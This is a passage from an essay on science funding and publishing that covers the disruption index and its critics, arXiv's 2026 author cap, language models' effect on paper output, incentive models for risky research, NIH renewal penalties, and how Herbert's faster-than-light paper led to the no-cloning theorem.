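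The results on disruption are the most disputed, because other researchers have criticised the measure itself. Its formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the work. Suppose F is 8, B is 2 and R is 10, which gives a score of 0.3. If authors start to write longer reference lists, older works get more citations from everybody, and R might rise to 90. The score drops to 0.06 although the paper's own readers have treated it exactly as before. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that this effect is enough on its own to push the measure towards zero over time.

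In the table, this criticism applies mainly to the fall from 8.8% to 0.6%, which depends on how high the scores are. The fall from 49% to 13% depends only on whether F is larger than B, which R does not affect. The criticism still applies to that fall in part, because an author who cites 60 works is more likely than one who cites 20 to include something from the paper's own reference list, which raises B.

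A separate criticism is that missing data distorted the results of a well-known 2023 study by Park and colleagues, which reported that the average paper had become far less disruptive since 1945. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found that a fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the study's charts, though they still counted towards its averages. Holst and colleagues looked up a sample of the papers with no recorded references, and 93% did list references in the original document. When they excluded the papers that scored 1, the decline almost completely disappeared.

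Although Holst and colleagues were not writing about Chu and Evans, Chu and Evans used the same measure on the same database. Because fields grow over time, many of their small fields come from early years with poorer records, so missing data could explain some of the apparent disruptiveness of small fields. Researchers still dispute whether disruption has declined. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes a corrected analysis that found disruption increasing in several areas of patenting, while Sobkowicz cites a 2026 review by Wu and colleagues that lists studies supporting the decline.

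This criticism doesn't apply to the findings on citation shares and the top-50 list, which don't use the disruption measure. But they still rely on equating progress with changes in who gets cited. A field could progress steadily in its specialties, each with its own short reading list, while everyone kept citing the same few classics in their introductions. Chu and Evans concede that their analysis covers only fields and large subfields.

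AI safety on its own is much smaller than the fields where they find the strongest effects. The peer-reviewed safety papers that *Whose Safety?* examined come to about 360 a year. But most of them compete with the far larger machine learning literature for reviewers and readers.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

In 2026 the argument about volume became practical at arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years.

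Volunteers moderate arXiv submissions, and those from September 2026 also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at any time. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well above it. AI tools have removed that limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

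Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement reported by 404 Media (Gault, 2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit large numbers of low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv also complained of thin papers on narrow questions, single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI. It had already tightened its rules three times in about a year. It stopped accepting unreviewed survey and opinion papers in computer science, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

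Dietterich's account is better evidence than the citation data that *bad* papers crowd out good ones, because it identifies which papers cause the problem and whom they harm. It is also what we would expect from the reading example, since a small team has to look at everything. The damage he describes is fairly mild, though, because anyone can still read a paper that appears two weeks late.

Prachee Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, objected the day after the cap took effect. Her main complaint is that arXiv has limited how much science it will accept to fit the hours its volunteers can spare. She argues that researchers who use AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and that a limit based on the old pace of writing will leave the public record further behind every month. She would rather have machines do more of the moderating.

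Avasthi also thinks the cap affects the wrong people. According to arXiv, a small share of authors cause the trouble, but the limit applies to everyone, including a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, so a paper mill (a business that sells fake or worthless papers) can rotate submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) noticed the same loophole and expects large collaborations to use it. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author with an unusual paper that a moderator might reject risks half of a month's allowance by submitting it, and may decide not to. If many authors reason like this, the cap will deter some of the unusual work that supporters of tolerance want to protect, and nobody will be able to count the papers that were never submitted.

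The criticism of the cap's aim seems right. The complaint about moderators' time is harder to accept, because that time is scarce with or without a cap. Without one, the queue gets longer and everyone's papers are delayed, which also rations moderation. Two papers a month is also more than most researchers write. Better tools could ease the shortage, as Avasthi says, but Boboris says the cap is meant to allow time to build them.

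Submissions did not fall in the first month of arXiv's author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 in October, a record and about 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate hardly changed. One month is too short to judge the policy, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The cap restricts only people who submit more than two papers a month, and they can ask a co-author to submit the third, so a small effect on the total would not be surprising.

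### Language models and the signs of quality

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could add to crowding out by making papers easier to write, and could also make weak papers harder to recognise. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs of both in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*.

One study examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social science server SSRN. To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and measured how its word choices differed from those of the human authors. They dated each author's adoption of language models from the first abstract that showed this pattern. Then they compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed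 no sign of using the tools. Adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN.

Output rose most, by up to 89.3%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and least, by 23.7%, among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra volume may therefore be sound research by people who used to spend months writing in a second language, and a filter that treated high output as a warning sign would penalise them.

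To assess quality, Kusumegi and colleagues looked at each preprint's writing complexity, measured by sentence and word length, and at whether it had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Polished academic prose used to be a weak sign that an author had taken care, but in AI-assisted papers it is now a weak sign that the author had not.

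Suppose, in the reading example, that fluent writing raises the share of weak papers that pass the skim from 20% to 50%. The skim then lets through 80 of the 100 good papers and 450 of the 900 weak ones, so only about eight of the researcher's 50 are good, down from 15. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer judge by the writing may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. That would resemble the shift toward famous papers that Chu and Evans describe, and it would hurt unknown authors most.

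The study doesn't establish that language models caused the rise in output. Its method can detect that an author has adopted a language model only when the author posts a paper, so a productive period with other causes may look like an effect of adoption. The data also end in June 2024, and the models available since then are far more capable.

Other results from the same study count against the crowding-out argument. If overload pushes people towards famous papers, a tool that searches the literature for them might lead them to less famous ones. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers than people who came through Google. Authors who adopted language models also cited works that were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. These shifts are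 small, but they are in the opposite direction to the one Chu and Evans found as fields grew.

The extra writing doesn't seem to be spread evenly. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, estimates that language models are used more in crowded research areas, in shorter papers and among authors who often post preprints. The extra papers should therefore add most to areas that are already crowded. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) studied the use of all kinds of AI tools in 41.3 million natural science papers. It found that scientists who used AI advanced in their careers, but research as a whole became narrower and moved towards topics that already had plenty of data. If so,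 scientists are making more attempts but less varied ones, and many similar attempts add little in a model where progress depends on the best of many tries.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, are less worried. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and found that most earlier trends continued after 2022. The variety of topics in physics and mathematics stayed flat. Computer science papers became more alike, but this began years before ChatGPT and continued at a nearly constant rate. In the health and life sciences, the apparent loss of variety came largely from standard passages about licensing and authors' roles. Papers in all five disciplines used scientific terms more densely, which Bekkerman and colleagues take as a sign that AI has not diluted scientific writing.

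That is useful evidence against the claim that language models have already made science uniform. It is less relevant to whether a flood of papers buries the good ones. Twice as many papers still take twice as long to read if their average vocabulary is the same, and a paper full of technical terms can have a worthless result. Reports from editors are less reassuring. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions one journal where submissions have risen 42% and the writing has got worse since ChatGPT appeared, though a single journal may not be typical.

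### Fewer papers or better sorting

In *Large language models are not the problem*, the astronomer Hiranya Peiris (2026) argues that concern about AI misses the underlying cause, which is that universities and funders have for decades rewarded the number of papers. She says that thin, poorly checked work filled the astronomy literature long before language models existed, and that an important skill for a scientist is learning which papers not to write. arXiv's figures partly support her argument, since submissions had already doubled between 2016 and 2024. A cap doesn't change the rewards, so authors still have good reason to look for ways around it.

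Chu and Evans don't recommend a cap either. They warn that limiting the number of papers without changing what advances a career could discourage new ideas, because researchers would play safe with the few papers they were allowed. They suggest that universities give more credit for fewer, deeper papers, and that the most widely read journals reserve space for work that builds less on its field's famous papers. Journals would then direct attention to unfamiliar ideas, while the rest of the literature would remain available.

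Avasthi's alternative also sorts papers without removing them. Real research leaves a trail of raw data, code and records of what the AI tools did. She proposes that papers linked to such a trail go through quickly while the others wait for a closer look. Software could check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data. This sounds workable for experiments and data analysis, as long as faking the trail remains harder than faking the paper. But a careful speculative essay has no raw data to attach, so it would wait in the slow queue with the junk papers.

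## The case for backing risky work but not careless work

The third camp objects to treating careful but risky research the same way as careless research. People in this camp agree with the first that breakthroughs often come from projects that were likely to fail, and with the second that careless work wastes other people's time. They think funders should forgive competent researchers whose ideas turn out wrong, but still insist on sound methods.

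One reason is that people learn much less from a failure when the work was careless. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, a careful experiment would detect it 90% of the time and a careless experiment only 50% of the time. Neither would give a positive result if the idea were wrong. If the careful experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls to about 2%, and researchers can move on. If the careless one finds nothing, the chance is still about 11%, and somebody may have to run the experiment again.

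A funder who sees only the results can't easily tell an unlucky researcher from a lazy one. Economists have worked out what kind of reward makes sense in that situation.

### Paying people to try things that may fail

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asked how an employer should pay somebody whose job is to try new methods. In the model, a worker can use a conventional method, try a new one or shirk in each of two periods, and each period ends in success or failure. The employer sees the result but not what the worker did. Both know how often the conventional method works. The new method looks worse than the conventional one at first, but a single success would make it look better.

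Suppose that the conventional method works half the time. The new method has an even chance of being a good one, which works 80% of the time, or a useless one, which never works, so a first attempt with it succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who tries it, keeps it after a success and goes back to the conventional method after a failure can expect 1.02 successes over the two periods. A worker who uses the conventional method throughout can expect 1.00. Trying the new method is slightly better, even though the first attempt will probably fail, because the worker learns something from the result. In general, it is worth trying when its initial chance of success is at least

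p / (1 + q − p)

where p is the conventional method's chance of success and q is the new method's chance after one success. In the example, the threshold is about 38%. With more periods it would be lower, since the worker could use a good method for longer.

Now suppose the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first period. A worker who tries the new method can then expect 0.72 successes, compared with 0.75 for the conventional method. If workers earn a bonus for each success, and we ignore the cost of effort, they will choose the conventional method. But the threat of dismissal also discourages shirking. Manso finds that it can help or hurt, depending on whether the worker is more tempted to shirk or to play safe.

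Manso then worked out the cheapest contract that would get a worker to experiment. It pays nothing for a success in the first period, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row, which in the example happen 32% of the time with the new method and 25% with the conventional one. It also pays for a success after a failure, because otherwise a worker who had failed would have no reason to keep working. So a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

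The cheapest contract can even pay for an early failure when the conventional method is so reliable that failing is a strong sign of having tried something else. Suppose the conventional method works 90% of the time, and the new one has an 85% chance of always working and a 15% chance of never working. A first failure is then 1.5 times as likely with the new method, while two successes are only 1.05 times as likely. But a worker can also fail by doing nothing, so a payment for failure has to come with a larger reward for later success.

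The employer has to promise all this in advance. A series of short contracts would cost more, and in some cases would not get the worker to experiment at all. Workers also need prompt feedback, because they can't decide whether to continue without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. For routine work, by contrast, Manso concludes that short contracts do just as well and that the employer should keep early results to itself. A funder that wants risky research would therefore make long commitments, talk to researchers often about their progress, and put off the final verdict.

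Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated lemonade stand and looked for the best location. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of people whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success finished with the best location, compared with 60% of people on a fixed wage and 40% of people on ordinary performance pay. But researchers rarely get feedback on their choices as quick or as clear as a lemonade stand's profits.

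Tolerance is also hard to put into practice. Manso reports that Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target of 30% failures, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. Executives considered raising the target to 40%. In an interview in *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies how science works, gives a similar example from research funding. The European Research Council boasted that 80% of the projects in a programme for high-risk research had produced major advances, which suggests that either the council was extraordinarily good at picking winners or the projects were not very risky.

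Manso's model allows for a worker who is lazy but not for one who fakes a success, a possibility that matters a great deal in research. A researcher who tests twenty hypotheses and reports only the one that seemed to work has done something close to faking, and larger rewards for success would make this more tempting. Manso notes that if an employer has even rough evidence of what the worker did, the best contract takes it into account, and gives it more weight as it becomes more accurate. Funders can get that kind of evidence by inspecting methods, data and code, which is an argument for demanding rigour while forgiving failure.

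### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grant holders

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect in working laboratories. They compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, with those supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The institute gives its investigators great freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The NIH reviews its grants more often, expects specific results agreed in advance, and is much less forgiving of failure when a grant comes up for renewal.

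The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints people who are already successful, so simply comparing its investigators with other scientists would mostly show that it chooses well. Azoulay and colleagues therefore chose a comparison group of NIH-funded scientists with similar achievements, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators. They then measured how each group's output changed over time. For example, if the Howard Hughes investigators had gone from four papers a year to seven, and the comparison group from four to five, they would have attributed two extra papers a year to the programme.

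Judging by the comparison, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics changed too, in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of research.

We would expect larger risks to produce more successes and more failures, but publishing more papers would do the same, and these researchers published 39% more. Adjusted for that increase, each paper was about 40% more likely to be a major success and about as likely as before to be a flop. So tolerating failure did not fill the literature with weak papers, which supports the third camp. It is less clear that the extra successes came from taking risks, because the flop rate did not rise, although projects that failed completely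 may never have led to a paper.

The comparison also can't show that tolerance caused the improvement. Nobody assigned the scientists to funders at random, and Howard Hughes may have recognised promise that their publication records did not yet show. Its investigators may also have had more money. Even if the programme caused the improvement, the freedom to change topic could have mattered more than the tolerance of failure, since the programme offered both.

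All the investigators were already among the best in their fields. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose people very strictly and then gave them leeway in their projects, which is close to what the third camp recommends. The results are weak evidence of how the same freedom would work for typical researchers, or for newcomers whose competence nobody has yet been able to judge.

### Which kinds of risk NIH reviewers penalise

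The third camp would have little to complain about if funders already treated risky projects fairly. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested this in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, using records of 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. A cycle is the period between one competitive review and the next. They studied whether researchers who already had an R01, the standard grant that keeps an American biomedical laboratory running, got it renewed. About 45% did.

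The table compares renewal rates for the riskiest and least risky tenths of grants, using four measures of risk based on the papers that came out of each grant. The comparison adjusts for factors such as the researcher's record, the institution and the review panel.

| Measure | What counts as high risk | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
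| Disruption | A paper that later authors cite without citing its references | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that are new to the researcher | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no other grant holder in the same area proposed that year | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of a grant's topic combinations that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. Novel work was renewed more often, by about as much as risky work was renewed less often. Controlling for novelty hardly reduced the penalty for risk.

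Two cases show that novelty and risk are different things. Marshall and Warren's idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was novel but fairly simple to test. They looked for the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that they inflamed his stomach. Judah Folkman's work on how tumours grow blood vessels was so uncertain and technically difficult that few scientists would build on it for more than a decade. By then, further work on the subject might no longer have counted as novel. A cautious funder can therefore support plenty of new ideas and still avoid the ones likely to fail.

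These results support only part of Mastroianni's premise that reviewers are unfair to novel, risky and interdisciplinary work. At the NIH, the premise holds up for risky work, but novelty seems to help. Other evidence on novelty is mixed. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals. Reviewers may be harder on a novel proposal than on a novel project that has already produced publications.

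An obvious weakness of the risk measures is that they come from results rather than proposals. A grant that produced one famous paper and one uncited paper might reflect a bold strategy, or just one good paper and one bad one. Adjusting for the number of papers and journal standing made some of the penalties smaller but did not remove them. Azoulay and Greenblatt also had to leave out grants that produced no papers, which probably include many of the clearest failures, and they could not tell whether a researcher without a renewal had been turned down or had never applied. They present their results as associations and do not claim that risk itself caused the lower renewal rates.

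### Whether the penalty is too large

Azoulay and Greenblatt say that riskier grants may deserve some penalty. Researchers are often too optimistic about their own projects, so a funder who accepted their estimates would support too many long shots. Public funders also have to show politicians steady progress, and some failures aren't a necessary step towards anything.

They give two reasons to think the penalty is still too large. First, risk should be most worthwhile when nobody knows much about a project's potential, because people will then learn the most from the result. Yet the penalties for pivoting and standing out were larger in more novel research. Second, on most of the measures, new investigators faced a larger penalty than established ones, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences faced a smaller one, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

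The other reason is that, after renewal, the riskier grants produced papers that inventors cited more often in patents. We would expect this if reviewers had held risky grants to a higher standard and renewed only the unusually good ones. For the measure based on extreme outcomes, however, the relationship reversed once Azoulay and Greenblatt allowed for how productive the original grant had been. These results are also averages, so a few spectacular successes could raise the figure for risky grants even if the ones reviewers narrowly rejected would have produced nothing useful.

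Direct evidence supports some caution about pivoting to a new discipline. Musser describes a study of 26 million papers by Dashun Wang and colleagues, which found that just over 7% of papers by people working in their usual discipline reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 2% for newcomers. The further researchers moved from their usual discipline, the worse their papers did. Wang thinks the main cause is that newcomers don't engage enough with existing knowledge in the field. Young scientists, who have little reputation to lose, suffered as much as older ones.

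So reviewers who mark down a researcher for changing direction may be making a sensible forecast. The evolutionary biologist Brandon Ogbunu objects that science owes its foundations to people who changed fields, citing Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* Both views can be right if changing fields usually goes badly and occasionally goes extremely well. But Wang and colleagues found that newcomers were at an even greater disadvantage in the top 1% and the top 0.1%, which makes it harder to argue that pivots are worse on average but more likely to produce a breakthrough.

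A more basic doubt is whether greater risk brings greater rewards in science at all. Curry, in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, says that people widely assume it does, but is not sure that it's true. Azoulay and Greenblatt adopt the assumption but acknowledge that there is little evidence for it. Backing a risky project makes sense only if success would be valuable enough to justify the odds, so a funder that treated a high chance of failure as a virtue in itself would waste money.

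### Why rewards for hard work discourage risk

Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that the way scientists reward one another can make science too cautious, even if reviewers are unbiased. Their model is similar to Manso's, except that scientists as a group both set the rewards and work under them.

Scientists choose how hard to work and how much risk to take, and other scientists see only what gets published. A failed project is therefore evidence that a scientist took a risk, but also that they didn't work hard. To encourage effort, the community has to give greater rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't, and this makes safe projects more attractive.

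Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example. Let e be effort and r be risk, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A project leads to a publication with probability e(1 − r), and a published result is worth r on average. The expected value of a project is then

e × r × (1 − r)

The expected value of a project is highest, at 0.25, when scientists work as hard as they can and take a risk of one half. The community could get them to do so by giving very large rewards for major discoveries and much smaller ones for modest results. But many hard-working scientists would then have little to show for their efforts through bad luck. Scientists who set their own rules prefer to spread the rewards more evenly, so they work less hard and take less risk. This leaves them better off but lowers the expected value to about 0.203, a loss of nearly a fifth.

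The loss disappears if the community can observe effort, even if it cannot observe risk. It can then reward everyone who works hard equally, whatever the result, so nobody has a reason to avoid a worthwhile risk. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the third camp, because it suggests that funders can tolerate more failure when they know more about how people worked.

Someone can work hard on a badly designed experiment, so effort doesn't guarantee rigour, but the same evidence often helps in judging both. If a laboratory keeps its data, code and a record of what it tried, an outsider has a way to tell a serious attempt from a half-hearted one. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that Registered Reports could make risky research more attractive. With a Registered Report, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so a disappointing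 answer does less damage to the author's career.

Scientists will let others monitor them only so closely. Bergstrom tells Musser that researchers might take more risks if they billed for their hours as lawyers do, but that he wouldn't want anybody looking over his shoulder. He would prefer funders to support people, let them follow their interests and evaluate the work afterwards. This resembles the Howard Hughes approach, which depends on choosing the right people.

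The model makes some strong simplifying assumptions, including that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project, so nobody has a track record that might help others interpret a failure. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists will take too little risk covers only the case in which effort affects the chance of publication and nothing else. They found the same pattern in a second example, where effort also improved the published result, and expect it to be common, but they have no general proof.

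Evidence on careers partly fits the model's emphasis on security. Wang and colleagues followed about 13,000 American faculty members and found that they published rapidly in the years before tenure, a permanent academic job. After tenure, those in fields like mathematics and economics published less and branched out into new subjects, and Wang concludes that people take more risk once they have tenure. Those in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry kept publishing at the same rate or faster.

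But insecurity can also lead people to take more risks. Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe, until one told him the odds of getting an academic job were now so poor that it made sense to gamble. If only an outstanding result will get someone a job, a long shot may be their best chance. Exaggerating a result may look equally attractive, so funders who see researchers taking more risks shouldn't assume they are useful ones.

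### Who decides what counts as careless

The first camp can fairly reply that somebody has to judge whether a project is rigorous, and funders usually ask the same reviewers who dislike risk. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers reviewed the research on science funding and concluded that it points to a bias against risky work. They attribute the bias partly to pressure for quick results and the widespread use of publication and citation counts. If reviewers have this bias, asking them to be strict only about rigour may change little except how they word their objections. A reviewer who thinks an idea is hopeless can write that the preliminary data are inadequate, and may sincerely believe it, as the NIH reviewers presumably did when they advised Mario Capecchi to drop the project that later won him a Nobel Prize.

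Review panels may make this worse. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite evidence that reviewers lower their scores after seeing a colleague's criticism by more than they raise them after seeing praise. Risky proposals tend to divide opinion, so they are more likely to have a critic on the panel. The burden also falls unevenly on researchers. Ogbunu tells his students to take risks, but warns them that unconventional work has to be "extra right" because people will try to discredit it.

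This reply shows that reviewers can confuse rigour with safety, but the two are different. Even experts often get it wrong when they predict whether an idea will work, but a reviewer can often tell from an experiment's design whether a failure would show that the idea was wrong, even without liking the idea. For example, the 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients. Someone who was sure that bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers could still have asked whether the stain would have shown any bacteria that were there.

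Risky work is harder to distinguish from careless work in conceptual research, such as a proposed mathematical definition of agency. A reviewer can check whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions and whether the author has dealt with obvious counterexamples. But the paper's value depends largely on whether the definition captures anything important, and a reviewer who thinks it doesn't will probably judge the whole paper poor. The third camp's advice is therefore easiest to follow for experiments and hardest in fields without agreed methods. Some funders partly avoid this problem by drawing lots among proposals that pass a basic check, so reviewers' opinions about which sound ideas are promising matter less.

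Researchers can also apply this distinction to their own projects. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment, suggests treating a project's acceptable chance of failure as a budget. Someone doing incremental work might tolerate a 10% chance of failure, while someone attempting something very ambitious might accept 90%. A project can fail because its main idea is a dead end, but also because the code is too hard to write or runs too slowly. Gao advises removing as much of this unnecessary risk as possible and spending the budget on the main idea.

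Suppose a researcher will accept a project with at least a 10% chance of success. If the engineering has only a 50% chance of working, the idea needs a 20% chance of being right. If the researcher is a very good engineer, or can hand the work to one, the engineering's chance of working might rise to 95%. The idea then needs only about a 10.5% chance of being right, so the researcher can try ideas that are about half as likely to be right.

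## Whether wrong or rejected work has led to discoveries

People on every side of this debate tell stories from the history of science, but these support different policies. A wrong paper that led to a discovery is a reason to publish some wrong papers, while a good proposal that reviewers turned down is a reason to choose or instruct reviewers differently. People less often tell stories about wrong work that used up years of effort and led nowhere, but those stories matter just as much.

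### The faster-than-light paper

The best-documented productive mistake began in 1981, when the journal *Foundations of Physics* received a paper by Nick Herbert on how to send messages faster than light, which special relativity forbids. *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (Ortigoso, 2018) lists some warning signs. Herbert had no academic post, gave a box number in Boulder Creek, California, as his address, and thanked the Esalen Institute, a centre of the New Age movement. He called the device FLASH, for "First Laser-Amplified Superluminal Hookup". Ortigoso thinks most editors would have rejected such a paper right away.

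The device relied on entangled photons, pairs of light particles whose properties stay linked however far apart they are. It used their polarisation, the way the light's electric field oscillates, which can be plane (vertical or horizontal) or circular (right-handed or left-handed). One physicist, Alice, chooses which kind of polarisation to measure on the first photon of each pair. The other photon, on its way to her colleague Bob, then takes on a polarisation of the same kind.

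Bob can't work out her choice from a single photon. A vertical photon that meets a detector for circular polarisation registers as right-handed or left-handed at random, so any one result could follow from either choice. Herbert proposed sending Bob's photon through a laser tube that would turn it into a burst of identical copies. In *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*, the physicist GianCarlo Ghirardi (2013) calculates what Bob would see if he then split the burst evenly among four detectors. With 400 copies, the counts would be as follows.

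| Alice measures | Bob's photon becomes | Vertical detector | Horizontal detector | Right-handed detector | Left-handed detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Vertical | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Plane | Horizontal | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Circular | Right-handed | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Circular | Left-handed | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Bob would only have to see which detector registered nothing. If it was one of the plane detectors, Alice had measured plane polarisation. By switching between the two measurements, she could send him dots and dashes that would arrive instantly.

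The mistake is in the copying. A right-handed photon is an equal combination, or superposition, of vertical and horizontal. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that whatever a device does to a combination is the same combination of what it does to the parts. Suppose that a device makes a perfect second copy of any vertical photon (V) and of any horizontal one (H). If it receives the combination aV + bH, where a and b are the weights of the two parts, linearity forces it to produce

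a VV + b HH

But two perfect copies of the original would be

a² VV + ab VH + ab HV + b² HH

The two expressions agree only if a or b is zero, so the device can copy vertical and horizontal photons but no mixture of them. If Bob measured the plane polarisation of two true copies of a right-handed photon, he would find one vertical and one horizontal half the time, but he would never get that result from the pair the device produces.

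So when Alice measures circular polarisation, the tube gives Bob a superposition of an all-vertical burst and an all-horizontal one, not a burst of right-handed photons. Scientific American's *The Faster-Than-Light Telegraph That Wasn't* explains that he receives only noise whatever she does. The general result, that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, is called the no-cloning theorem. It is now a foundation of quantum cryptography, because an eavesdropper can't secretly copy the particles that carry a key.

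The physicist Asher Peres was one of the journal's two referees. More than twenty years later, in *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name*, he explained why he had recommended a paper he knew was wrong. The paper conflicted with relativity, and Peres assumed that Herbert knew this too. But the argument didn't use relativity, so the error had to be somewhere else, perhaps in the laser physics, much of which Peres didn't know. He told the editor that the paper was obviously wrong, but that it would attract a lot of interest and that finding the error would lead to significant progress. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published the no-cloning theorem in *Nature* in October 1982, referring to Herbert in their first sentence. Dennis Dieks published it independently at about the same time.

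Herbert's mistake was unusually useful because he described a specific device and said what each part would do, so a critic could find the exact step that failed. That step wasn't obvious. Ghirardi recalls that two other physicists, Gozzini and Peierls, were trying to refute Herbert by appealing to noise in the laser, which would have shown only that this device was too crude. Peres didn't think that wrong papers in general deserve publication. He ends his essay by saying that many other wrong papers have appeared in reputable journals, some by renowned scientists, and that their bad influence may last for years.

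### Whether Herbert supplied the idea or the attention

Ghirardi, the other referee, advised the journal to reject the paper. In his report of April 1981, he correctly explained that a tube that copies plane-polarised photons can't also copy circularly polarised ones, because quantum mechanics is linear. Peres calls this a special case of the theorem. Ghirardi replies that his argument was the same as the published ones and just as general. The wording of the report, which the journal's editor released in 2002, supports Ghirardi, because he discusses four polarisations but adds that the point applies to any superposition of vertical and horizontal.

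Ghirardi had proved the theorem about eighteen months before it appeared in *Nature*, while arguing as a referee against publishing Herbert's paper. He says that Herbert's manuscript led him to the proof, which supports the view that mistakes can be productive. But a referee has to read a paper whether or not the journal accepts it, so the proof didn't depend on the paper being accepted. Ghirardi's proof had few readers because he didn't publish it until 1983, a delay he later called a mistake.

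The others may also have learned of Herbert's paper before it was published. *Nature* received Wootters and Zurek's letter on 11 August 1982, and Dieks's paper reached its journal six days later. Herbert's paper didn't come out until the December issue, so all three had presumably read a copy already in circulation. They may have taken it more seriously because a journal had accepted it, but Peres's decision probably mattered less than he believed.

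Ortigoso also found an earlier proof, in a paper by James Park in the first issue of *Foundations of Physics*, in 1970, twelve years before the same journal published Herbert. Park wanted to know whether anyone could measure a particle without disturbing it. One way would be to copy its state onto a second particle and measure that one. Park assumed that a single process could copy every state, worked out what it would have to do in three cases, and reached the absurd result that 1/√2 equals 1/2.

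Park did not mention this proof in his abstract or conclusions, and nobody seems to have noticed it. Ortigoso counted 11 citations of the paper, none of them for the proof, compared with more than 2,000 for Wootters and Zurek. One of the 11 is by Peres, Wootters and several colleagues, who cite Park for another point in the same sentence where they credit Wootters and Zurek with the theorem.

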